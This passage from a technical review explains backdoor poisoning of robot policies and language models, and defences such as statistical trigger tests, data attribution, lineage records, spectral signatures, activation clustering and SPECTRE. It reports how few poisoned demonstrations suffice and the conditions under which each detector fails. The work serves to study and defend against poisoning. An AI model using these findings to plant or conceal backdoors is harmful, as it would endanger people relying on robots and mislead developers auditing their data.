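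$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{500}{5}}=\frac{252}{255{,}244{,}687{,}600}\approx 9.9\times10^{-10}$$

or about one in a billion. The auditor will have tested many other objects too, and each gives chance another opportunity. Multiplying by the number of tests gives an upper limit on the overall risk of a coincidence. For 1,000 objects it is about one in a million. For all 499,500 pairs of those objects it is about one in 2,000, so the auditor can afford to look for triggers that combine two objects.

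The evidence weakens quickly as the number of poisoned episodes falls. The figures below assume that ten of 500 episodes are flagged and that those ten include every episode containing the object.

| Episodes containing the object | Probability by chance | Coincidences expected among 1,000 such objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,800 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 170,000 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

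Three poisoned episodes are about the minimum for a convincing result. A single one was enough to plant the gripper-opening behaviour in DropVLA, but it would be hard to tell apart from a coincidental match. Missed episodes also weaken the evidence. If the software flags ten episodes, including only three of the five with the cup, the probability of catching at least three by chance rises to about 1 in 18,000, and a search over 1,000 objects would have up to a 6% chance of producing such a match.

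All these figures are calculated as if episodes were independent, but real recordings aren't. A cup left on the bench while a new operator was learning the controls would produce the same pattern without any poisoning. Comparing episodes only within the same recording session would remove some of these cases. Even then, a match is only a reason to watch five recordings closely. Telling a planted trigger from an accidental correlation takes further work.

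The test also requires the object list to cover everything in view, because the arm may never touch the trigger. In the carrot example, it touches the knife but not the eggplant that triggered the backdoor. Detectors miss objects they have no name for, as well as small objects, which Zhou and colleagues found can still serve as triggers.

An object that is common in clean data is harder to single out. Suppose the cup also stands on the table in 100 clean episodes, including one of the five false alarms. It then appears in 105 episodes, including six of the ten flagged ones. Chance alone would produce at least that much overlap about once in 130 tries, so among 1,000 equally common objects the auditor should expect seven or eight matches at least as good as this one. Using a common object also has a drawback for the attacker, because the 100 clean recordings teach the policy to carry on normally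 when it sees the cup.

Comparing episodes with their instructions cannot detect clean-label poisoning, because every poisoned episode follows its instruction. The data still contain what Kalra and colleagues describe as a spurious correlation between the trigger and an action. An auditor could test each object for correlation with each action, but robot data contain many legitimate correlations of this kind. For example, pots tend to be in view when a robot is putting things into pots.

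### Tracing bad behaviour back to its episodes

If a robot has already misbehaved, an investigator can look for the training episodes that led to the misbehaviour. This method, called data attribution, estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model did. An investigator with access to the trained policy can use it without having to guess what the trigger looks like.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted attribution to robots. Suppose the policy took action $a'$ in situation $s'$ during a rollout. The influence on that choice of one recorded step, with situation $s$ and action $a$, is

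$$\Psi=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

The last factor, together with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the recorded step pushes the policy's weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and accounts for how much the rest of the data limits that change. The first factor measures whether the resulting change makes $a'$ more probable. CUPID adds up these scores over whole demonstrations and rollouts, weighting successful rollouts by +1 and failed ones by −1, to rank demonstrations by how much they help or harm the policy.

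One of CUPID's experiments looks a lot like an accidental backdoor. A robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the training data, horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. CUPID traced the failures to the horizontal pulls recorded against white. After the researchers used these results to filter the data and retrained the policy, the success rate was 84%.

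The white background was present in every test. If the tests don't include a planted trigger, CUPID will rank the demonstrations by their effect on ordinary failures, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to approving a new policy. An investigator wouldn't need successful runs for comparison. In another experiment, the original policy failed every time, and CUPID still identified which demonstrations to remove.

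The computation required used to be a serious obstacle for large policies. CUPID takes about as much computation as training, and Agia and colleagues computed its scores for small policies. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the calculation for a VLA trained on 50 tasks from 8,054.6 GPU-hours to 25.7. They built their method to select useful training data and did not test it on poisoned data.

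The tests on actual backdoors used language models. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, 500 of them poisoned. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of triggered questions. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on the planted answers. The best version of an attribution method called TracIn placed 84% of the poisoned examples in the top 500, and removing those 500 and retraining cut the attack success rate to about 5%. TRAK, which CUPID relies on, found at most 20% of the poisoned examples, and removing the examples it selected left the backdoor almost intact.

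The starting point mattered just as much. TracIn's average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.87 when the researchers started from triggered questions and 0.31 when they started from the same wrong answers without the trigger. This suggests that an investigator needs a record of the backdoor in action. It is less clear which method to use. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), methods that compare training gradients did poorly on a similar problem, while one that traces the model's internal representations found nearly all the poison. TracIn also uses gradients, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and a robotics team would have to test the methods on backdoors it had planted itself.

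### What records of origin can establish

A defender can also ask who made the recordings, but shared robot data often comes from a large number of strangers. Users of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, share recordings from labs and homes. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) reports that LeRobot's community collection held 481 datasets with 22,900 episodes, and tests how little poisoned data a malicious contributor would need.

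The experiment used smolVLA, a small open VLA, on a low-cost arm that had to place a Lego brick on a black square. The trigger was a made-up word in the instruction, not an object. With three poisoned episodes alongside 320 clean ones, the arm locked into a fixed position and failed in all 90 trials that included the word. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as an unpoisoned policy did. A single poisoned episode reduced success with the word to 6.7%. The unfamiliar word itself caused part of that drop, since it also reduced the unpoisoned policy's success to 27.8%.

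At the same rate, poisoning the whole LeRobot collection would take about 230 episodes. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the effect would hold at that scale. Language-model research suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may stay roughly constant as a dataset grows. If so, an attacker would need fewer than 230.

A short script could catch every episode like these, because each shows one still image for its full 15 seconds while the recorded command never changes. Carefully made poison would be harder to catch. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* checked that each of its five planted demonstrations succeeded, replayed the actions independently and confirmed that images and actions lined up. A quality check that looks for broken or failed recordings would therefore pass all five.

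Lineage records track what happens to an episode after someone contributes it. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that stores a hash of each artifact (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Before training, the system freezes the list of selected episodes in a "dataset lock" and links the resulting policy to that list. If an auditor later finds a poisoned episode, the team can look up every policy trained on it and check whether anyone changed the file after admission.

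None of this shows that the recording was free of poisoning when it arrived, because a poisoned episode also produces a valid hash. The tamper-evident event log in *Traceable World State* (2026) has the same limit. It can reveal later changes to a robot's records but not a false entry made at the start.

RoboLineage does review content, using AI models to examine each recording and judge whether the task succeeded. In a test on 500 rollouts, the system admitted about four (2.1%) of the 194 that human experts had rejected. The test used ordinary rollouts, none of them deliberately poisoned. This kind of review has a fair chance of catching a GoBA-style episode, which fails its stated task, but a clean-label episode would pass. Model fees came to $11.60 for 30 rollouts. At that rate, reviewing all 22,900 LeRobot episodes would cost about $9,000, so cost is a poor reason to skip the review.

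Complete histories of robotics data are still rare. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026), a robot-testing paper, reports no known earlier study that had modelled the provenance of such data. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that judges whether robots have completed their tasks. It pins the exact version of the model's weights and publishes hashes of its example clips, but it also reports that the availability of some community sources has changed and that the licences of the training data can't be fully documented. Starting to keep records now won't fill such gaps in older collections.

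### Simulated objects and generated recordings

Some harmful training data is produced without a human operator. Many teams train policies in simulators and download the 3D objects they need. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the platforms that distribute these objects. In one repository, third-party accounts had contributed 2,268 of 3,358 models. The platforms' published review policies mainly covered malware, copyright and file format.

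A simulated object has one shape for display and another, usually simpler, for calculating contact. Xu and colleagues showed that tampering with the contact shape can produce a policy that works in simulation but fails on the real object. On a real arm, policies trained on untouched objects succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, compared with 31.7% for policies trained on altered ones. The tampering gets past an audit of recordings because the arm's movements look right in the simulated scene. It is not a backdoor in the sense used here, since it has no separate trigger.

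Detection was poor. Unaltered objects also have mismatched shapes, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. The best geometric measures caught three of nine altered objects while wrongly flagging about 5% of 78 unaltered ones. GPT-5 caught seven of the nine from rendered images but also flagged 41 of the 78 unaltered ones.

Generated data raises a similar problem. A world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change as a robot acts, and teams can use one to produce synthetic demonstrations. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a data provider whose recordings look safe and produce a safe policy when used directly for training. The harm appears only after a world model learns from the recordings and generates new data. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned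 generator can create many poisoned trajectories. An auditor therefore has to check the generated episodes as well as the human ones, and the lineage record for each generated episode should name the generator and the recordings that trained it.

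## How do spectral signatures and activation clustering find poisoned examples?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both look for poisoned examples by comparing how a network trained on the suspect data represents each example. Among examples that share a label, the poisoned ones often form a separate group in these representations, even if they look ordinary to a person. Both methods date from 2018 and worked almost perfectly in their first tests. They did much worse in later tests, especially when poisoned examples were very rare or made up half of a class.

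Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that a network trained on poisoned data must represent the trigger somewhere. In Gu and colleagues' stop-sign backdoor, the network gives the same label to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow note, but it labels the stop signs that way because of the note. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label. When they ran their method directly on the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) report in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that clustering raw images of handwritten digits sorted 58.6% of them correctly into clean and poisoned, while clustering the network's internal values sorted 99.97% correctly.

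### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues handles one label at a time. The defender collects the representation $r_i$ of every training example with that label, usually from one of the network's later layers, and subtracts the average representation $\bar r$. The next step is to find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. This is the top right singular vector $v$ of the matrix that has them as its rows. Each example then gets the score

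$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

which is large if the example lies far from the average in that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

If the defender assumes that at most $m$ examples are poisoned, the method removes $1.5m$ examples from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker targeted. With ten labels and a limit of 500, it removes 7,500 examples, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

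### Why a small group changes the variance

Let $e$ be the poisoned share of the class, and let $D$ be the average representation of the poisoned examples minus that of the clean ones. The average over the whole class then lies a distance $e|D|$ from the clean centre and $(1-e)|D|$ from the poisoned centre, on the line between them. These offsets contribute to the covariance of the class, with each group weighted by its share:

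$$(1-e)\,e^2\,DD^{\top}+e\,(1-e)^2\,DD^{\top}=e(1-e)\,DD^{\top}$$

Adding the spread within each group gives the full covariance,

$$\Sigma=(1-e)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+e\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+e(1-e)\,DD^{\top}$$

The last term adds a variance of $e(1-e)|D|^2$ along $D$ only. If this is large compared with the ordinary variation in the class, $v$ points nearly along $D$ and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

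Suppose the variance within each group is 1 in every direction and 5% of the class is poisoned. A shift of length 10 adds $0.0475\times100=4.75$, so the variance is 5.75 along $D$ and 1 in every other direction, which is easy to detect. A shift of length 2 adds only 0.19. With unlimited data, 1.19 would still be the largest variance, but in practice sampling noise hides it. For 5,000 examples with 512-dimensional representations, random-matrix theory predicts that the largest measured variance from noise alone will be about $(1+\sqrt{512/5000})^2\approx1.74$. Even if $D$ were known, removing the top 7.5% of scores along it would catch just under half of the poison, assuming the values are normally distributed.

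Tran and colleagues proved that the method works whenever

$$|D|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Under this condition some cutoff exists that less than a share $e$ of the clean examples exceed and less than a share $e$ of the poisoned examples fall below. With unit variance, the required shift is about 11 when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24 when 1% is. Rarer poison has to lie further out. The method can succeed with smaller shifts than these, since the proof gives a sufficient condition and nobody tuned the constant.

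### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also work through the labels one at a time, using each example's activations from the last hidden layer. They first compress these activations to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, because distances between points become less informative in hundreds of dimensions. Then they apply two-means clustering, which places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

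Two-means splits every class into two clusters, even a clean one, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this. The one that needs the least computation uses cluster size. If an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, a cluster with less than 20% of the class's examples is suspect, because clean classes tend to split more evenly.

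The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all examples. A high average means that the clusters really are separate.

In exclusionary reclassification, the test that takes the most computation, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. If those are the stop signs with the note on them, the network will classify them as stop signs rather than as their recorded label. Let $l$ be the number of examples classified as their recorded label and $p$ the number classified as the most common other class. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned, and its images probably came from the other class.

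### Both methods on ten images

Suppose ten training images are labeled "speed limit", but two of them show stop signs with notes on them, and the network represents each image by two numbers.

| Images | Representations | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|
| Three real speed-limit signs | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 1) | 0 |
| Two real speed-limit signs | (2, 0), (−2, 0) | 1 |
| Three real speed-limit signs | (1, −1), (−1, −1), (0, −1) | 4 |
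| Two stop signs with notes | (1, 5), (−1, 5) | 16 |

The average representation is (0, 1). The variance is 1.4 for the first number and 4.6 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated, so the top direction is along the second number. By the formula, a poisoned share of 0.2 and a shift of 5 add $0.16\times25=4$ of that 4.6. Each image's score is the squared distance of its second number from 1. A defender who assumes at most two poisoned images removes three images, in this case both stop signs and one of the real signs that scored 4.

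Two-means clustering puts the stop signs in their own cluster, which holds 20% of the images, and the average silhouette score is 0.59. Without the stop signs, it splits the eight real signs into groups of five and three, and the score drops to 0.27.

If the stop signs are closer, at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the shift is 2, the added variance is 0.64, and the second number's total variance is 1.24. This is less than the first number's variance of 1.4, so the top direction becomes the first number, which is unrelated to the trigger. The real signs at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) get the highest scores. Clustering also fails, because splitting the ten images roughly in half fits them better than giving the stop signs their own cluster.

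### The first results

Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L shape. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. With 500, the removal step left at most seven poisoned images behind. With 250, it usually left fewer than 15, but in one case it left 57. Even in that case, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, presumably because 57 images were too few to recreate the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

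To test whether a varied class could hide the poison, the researchers merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and poisoned it with car images. The method removed every poisoned image.

Chen and colleagues tested clustering on two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they poisoned 10% of each class. In LISA, which contains American traffic signs, they recreated the stop-sign backdoor, using an image of a sticky note as the trigger. In a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a review. Clustering separated clean from poisoned examples almost perfectly on MNIST and without error on the other two datasets. Results were nearly the same when one class combined several types of example, such as the digits 7, 8 and 9.

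The three tests for picking out the poisoned cluster differed in reliability. Exclusionary reclassification gave scores of 0.13 or less for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Cluster size also worked, though clean classes sometimes split into clusters of 30% and 70%. Silhouette scores overlapped, with one class scoring 0.09 both when poisoned and when clean.

These conditions were easy by current standards. In the LISA experiments, the researchers poisoned 15% or 33% of a class because they couldn't implant the backdoor with 10% or less. The robot attacks described earlier have worked with 1% or less of the demonstrations poisoned.

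### Finding weaker signals with SPECTRE

The second version of the ten-image example failed because the clean images varied more in a direction unrelated to the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in real networks and corrected for it by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction.

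In the example, the clean variances are 1.5 and 0.75. The defender divides each squared distance from the clean centre by the matching variance. Along the second number, the two stop signs then score 5.3 and the real signs score at most 1.3. The second number also becomes the top direction again, so the defender would find the poison at a shift of 2.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so they can't compute the clean covariance directly. The covariance of the whole class includes the poisoned examples, and whitening with it would weaken the signal the defender is looking for. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which recovers the covariance of the clean majority even when a small share of the data is corrupted. Such estimators need a lot of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class for representations of 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations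 to a much smaller number of dimensions, $k$.

It also replaces the score. In place of a single direction it uses

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened representation and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened representations. This comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with more variance, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. At $\alpha=0$ every direction counts equally, and as $\alpha$ grows the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues set it to 4. In one test with 500 poisoned images, their setting left none behind, while the top direction alone left 118.

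The table shows how often a one-pixel trigger still worked on CIFAR-10 after each defence and retraining.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older methods made the backdoor stronger. They removed mostly clean images from the target class, so poison made up a larger share of what remained. The result for 250 images is also far worse than Tran and colleagues reported for the same number. The two studies used different triggers and pairs of classes, which suggests the original success depended on details a defender can't observe. The clustering figures may be somewhat unfair to activation clustering, because this version removed a random selection from the poisoned cluster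 rather than all of it.

SPECTRE also did well on clean-label poisoning. In one such test, it removed all 125 poisoned images, while clustering removed 17 and spectral signatures removed one. It also removes images from only one class, choosing the class and the value of $k$ with the highest average outlier score. It identified the right class in every experiment where the undefended backdoor worked more than a third of the time. However, Hayase and colleagues based the number of images to remove on the true number of poisoned ones. They report that the exact number makes little difference, but a real defender would have to guess how many images were poisoned.

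### Using several directions

A simpler refinement keeps the original method but scores examples along several singular vectors instead of one. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested between one and 50 vectors on models that summarize computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the average attack success rate after cleaning and retraining was 97.8% with fewer than ten vectors and 10.8% with ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, because rare poison adds little variance, so its direction may rank well below the top singular vector.

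At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, they recommend fewer vectors. The evidence for this is weak, because the averages differed by only about six and two percentage points, with margins of error of six to 12 points. At those rates the backdoor usually survived however many vectors they used. The best setting for each attack worked much better than the usual one, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.3%, but the researchers found these settings by trying every option against a known trigger.

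In these experiments, the share of poisoned examples removed had a correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, while the share of the remaining data that was clean had a correlation of 0.76. That makes sense for backdoors that need few poisoned examples. Removing nine-tenths of the poison from a dataset that is 10% poisoned still leaves about 1%, which was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

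### What both methods assume

Both methods need class labels because they compare each example with others in the same class. Robot demonstrations don't come with such labels, which is one reason both methods work less well on robot data. They also work less well on physical triggers.

Both methods also require the poisoned examples to be a minority of their class, which a low overall poisoning rate doesn't guarantee. If poison makes up a share $p$ of the dataset and the target class originally made up a share $q$, the poisoned share of that class is $p/(q+p)$. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. Each class is a tenth of that dataset, so half of the target class was poisoned. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, and neither method found it.

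Clustering flagged nothing, probably because Tamang's version ignores any cluster that contains more than 35% of its class. Spectral scores ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral scores did so poorly, but the result follows from the derivation above. When $e=0.5$, the clean and poisoned centres lie equally far from the class average on opposite sides, so their projections differ only in sign, and squaring removes that difference. If more than half of a class were poisoned, the clean examples would tend to score higher.

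The 35% limit is meant to prevent false alarms on clean classes, but it doesn't always. In five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data that differed only in random seed, clustering flagged about 3% of the images in two runs and none in the other three.

Clean and poisoned examples don't always separate inside the network either. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates them poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher.

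Finally, spectral signatures need an upper limit on the amount of poison. The method always removes a quota of examples based on this limit, so it leaves poison in the data if the limit is too low and discards clean examples if the limit is too high or the dataset has no poison. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of spoken commands, spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data, and the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poison and 24% of the clean data, which is worse than picking examples at random.

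### Recent alternatives

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested both 2018 methods against ten kinds of backdoor on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had twice as many images as the others. Depending on the attack, spectral signatures found 8% to 62% of the poisoned images, and activation clustering found 4% to 67%. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, each method missed all of the poisoned images in at least one attack. Uneven classes are normal outside benchmarks, so these figures are probably a better guide to everyday performance than the original ones, although the team that reported them was presenting a rival method.

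That method, RPP, judges each image separately by adding random noise to it and measuring how much the network's predicted probabilities change. A trigger is a strong signal, so the predictions for poisoned images tend to change less. The defender sets the cutoff using about 100 images known to be clean. RPP found 87% to 97% of the poisoned images in the mildly uneven dataset and 52% to 100% in the very uneven one. In theory, its false alarm rate should be no more than about 6% for these settings, but it was higher in seven of the ten attacks on the mildly uneven data and reached 24.7% in one.

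Another approach uses training loss, which tends to be low for poisoned examples because networks usually learn a trigger more easily than the real features of a class. Some clean examples also have a low loss, and no fixed cutoff separates them from the poisoned ones, so *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison, and retrains on it to make the difference in loss clearer. Repeating this produces a network that has learned the backdoor especially well, which the defender uses as a reference for filtering the full dataset.

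Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a handful of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. A network trained on a different dataset converts every image into a vector $z$, and each suspect image $i$ gets the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the confirmed examples, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned one and 0 for a clean one, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. The method fits no parameters to the confirmed examples, so it can't overfit them, even if there are only a few.

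In tests on poisoning aimed at a single image, with no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples and discarded less than 2% of the data. Against four clean-label backdoors, it was the only method tested that suppressed the attacks without discarding too much of the training set. But SAGE needs a few confirmed poisoned examples to start from, and these can be hard to get. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this subtle kind. A robotics team that has traced an incident to two or three poisoned episodes would already have some confirmed examples. No one appears to have tried the method on robot demonstrations, where it would need a network that places episodes with the same trigger close together.

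## Why do spectral signatures and activation clustering weaken on physical objects and robot data?

Physical objects may weaken spectral signatures and activation clustering because a trained network already has features that respond to them, so the poisoned examples stand out less. Robot demonstrations are even harder to filter because they have no classes, and differences between tasks, scenes and robots can outweigh the difference that a trigger makes. Both filters have mostly done badly in tests on control policies. But nobody appears to have published a test of spectral signatures on VLA demonstrations, so part of the case against the filters is untested.

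### Both filters on real photographs

The main evidence on physical triggers comes from Wenger and colleagues, who poisoned a quarter of the training photographs for their face-recognition networks and ran both filters on them. The table shows the average share of poisoned photographs that each filter caught.

| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% |
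| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% |
| Tattoo (outline) | 43% | 54% |
| Tattoo (filled in) | 44% | 48% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% |

Clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs, a higher rate than for poisoned ones. Its detection rate varied widely by target person, with standard deviations of 17 to 31 percentage points.

When the researchers removed the photographs that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. The number of poisoned photographs left in the training set helps explain this. The set originally had about 428 clean photographs and 143 poisoned ones, and the filter missed about 80 of the poisoned ones. These made up at least 15% of the remaining photographs, and Wenger and colleagues had found that 15% to 25% was enough for a working backdoor.

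The researchers attribute this to the triggers being real objects. Both filters assume that a triggered input activates different neurons from a clean one, which is plausible when the trigger is a block of random pixels that resembles nothing else in the data. But the networks had already trained on a large collection of faces, presumably including people in sunglasses and headscarves, so they could represent these objects with existing features. To measure the overlap, the researchers correlated neuron activations for clean and triggered photographs and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer (1 would mean identical patterns). Consistent with their explanation, they also found that more than half of 26 everyday accessories, including headbands and hats, activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, so the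 networks hadn't learned to treat the bandana as unique.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. According to the table's caption, they all come from one network with a sunglasses backdoor. If so, the other five objects weren't triggers for that network, and it would respond to a tattooed face much as it does to a bare one. Sunglasses, which would be the only trigger among the six objects, had the lowest correlation in both layers. A high correlation also doesn't rule out detection, because the filters depend on how far apart the clean and poisoned groups are relative to the spread within each group.

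### How far the result carries over

The 25% poisoning rate could also have made both spectral signatures and activation clustering fail, even if the network had represented the trigger very distinctly. The dataset had ten people, so each had about 43 clean training photographs on average. Adding 143 poisoned photographs to one person's class makes it about 77% poison. When most of a class is poison, spectral signatures tend to remove clean photographs first, as the covariance derivation showed. If clustering treats the smaller cluster as suspect, even a perfect split would lead it to flag the clean photographs.

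The test therefore shows that the filters can fail on physical triggers, but not that the physical objects caused the failure. Digital triggers also defeated both filters in several of the image tests described earlier. *PiDAn* (2022), which presents a rival method, reports that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images on ImageNet and less than 30% on a German traffic sign dataset. A cleaner experiment would use the same everyday objects but poison about 5% of a large class.

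Correctly labelled poison can be even harder to find. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and showed no visible trigger. They used ten pairs of ImageNet classes, each with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images in the target class, and specified which class the filter should search. It flagged 135 images per pair. In eight pairs it caught none of the poisoned images, and in the other two it caught 8 and 55. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images per pair.

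### What changes with robot demonstrations

All of these results come from classifiers. Robot demonstrations have no class labels, and two frames rarely have exactly the same command, so the defender has to pool all the frames or group them in some other way.

Pooling mixes the trigger's signal with every other difference in the dataset. Suppose, as in the earlier covariance example, that the variance within each group is 1 in every direction and the trigger shifts representations by 10. If 1% of the pooled data is poisoned, the added variance is

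$$e(1-e)|D|^2=0.01\times0.99\times100=0.99$$

which gives a total of 1.99 along the trigger's direction. Now suppose that differences between tasks give the clean data a variance of 9 along another direction. The top singular vector will point along the task difference, and the filter will remove examples of the most unusual tasks. To become the top direction, the trigger would have to shift the representations by more than 28. At a 10% poisoning rate, a shift of about 9.5 would be enough.

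The poisoned examples in this case lie ten standard deviations from the clean ones along the trigger's direction, so anyone who knows that direction can still separate them easily. Finding it is hard for the defender because the average representations of ten tasks can differ along nine directions, and different operators, cameras and robot arms add more.

Demonstrations also contain less independent data than their number of frames suggests, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Take 50 demonstrations of 150 frames each, and suppose that any two frames from the same demonstration have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of independent frames is

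$$\frac{50\times150}{1+149\times0.5}\approx99$$

rather than 7,500. With 512-dimensional representations and a true variance of 1 in every direction, noise alone could then produce a measured variance of roughly 10, compared with about 1.6 if all 7,500 frames were independent. Clustering is vulnerable too. If someone recorded one clean demonstration with a lamp switched off, its frames could form the most distinct cluster in the dataset.

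The planted behaviour may also involve several different outputs. In Gu and colleagues' attack, every poisoned stop sign gets the label "speed limit", which pulls the representations of those images together. In a GoBA-style demonstration, the arm approaches a box, grips it, carries it and lets go, and each stage needs different commands. The poisoned frames may therefore end up closer to clean frames from the same stage than to one another. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports a similar effect in vision-language models, where spectral signatures failed when the planted output varied from one example to the next.

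### Tests on control policies

The action is an obvious substitute for class labels. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti et al., 2019) tested this on a network that plays the video game Breakout, which has only four actions. A small patch of pixels triggered one particular action. The researchers split the activations of frames that led to that action into two clusters, but the triggered frames didn't get their own cluster, even when they made up 10% of the frames inspected. On clean frames, the network seemed to choose the action for two different reasons, so the clusters reflected those reasons and the triggered frames fell inside one of them. Using three clusters did isolate the triggered frames, but the researchers could tell only because they knew which frames were poisoned. A robot arm probably closes its gripper for many more than two reasons, which would make the right number of clusters even harder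 to guess.

*Stop-and-Go* (2020) describes a similar failure with a trigger closer to a physical one. A particular combination of simulated cars' speeds and the distances between them made an automated car brake or accelerate at the wrong moment. The data contained 800 triggered samples and 80,000 clean ones. For spectral signatures, the researchers grouped the samples by whether the car was accelerating or braking. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering separated the triggered samples, and the silhouette score was almost the same for poisoned data (0.75) as for clean data (0.74).

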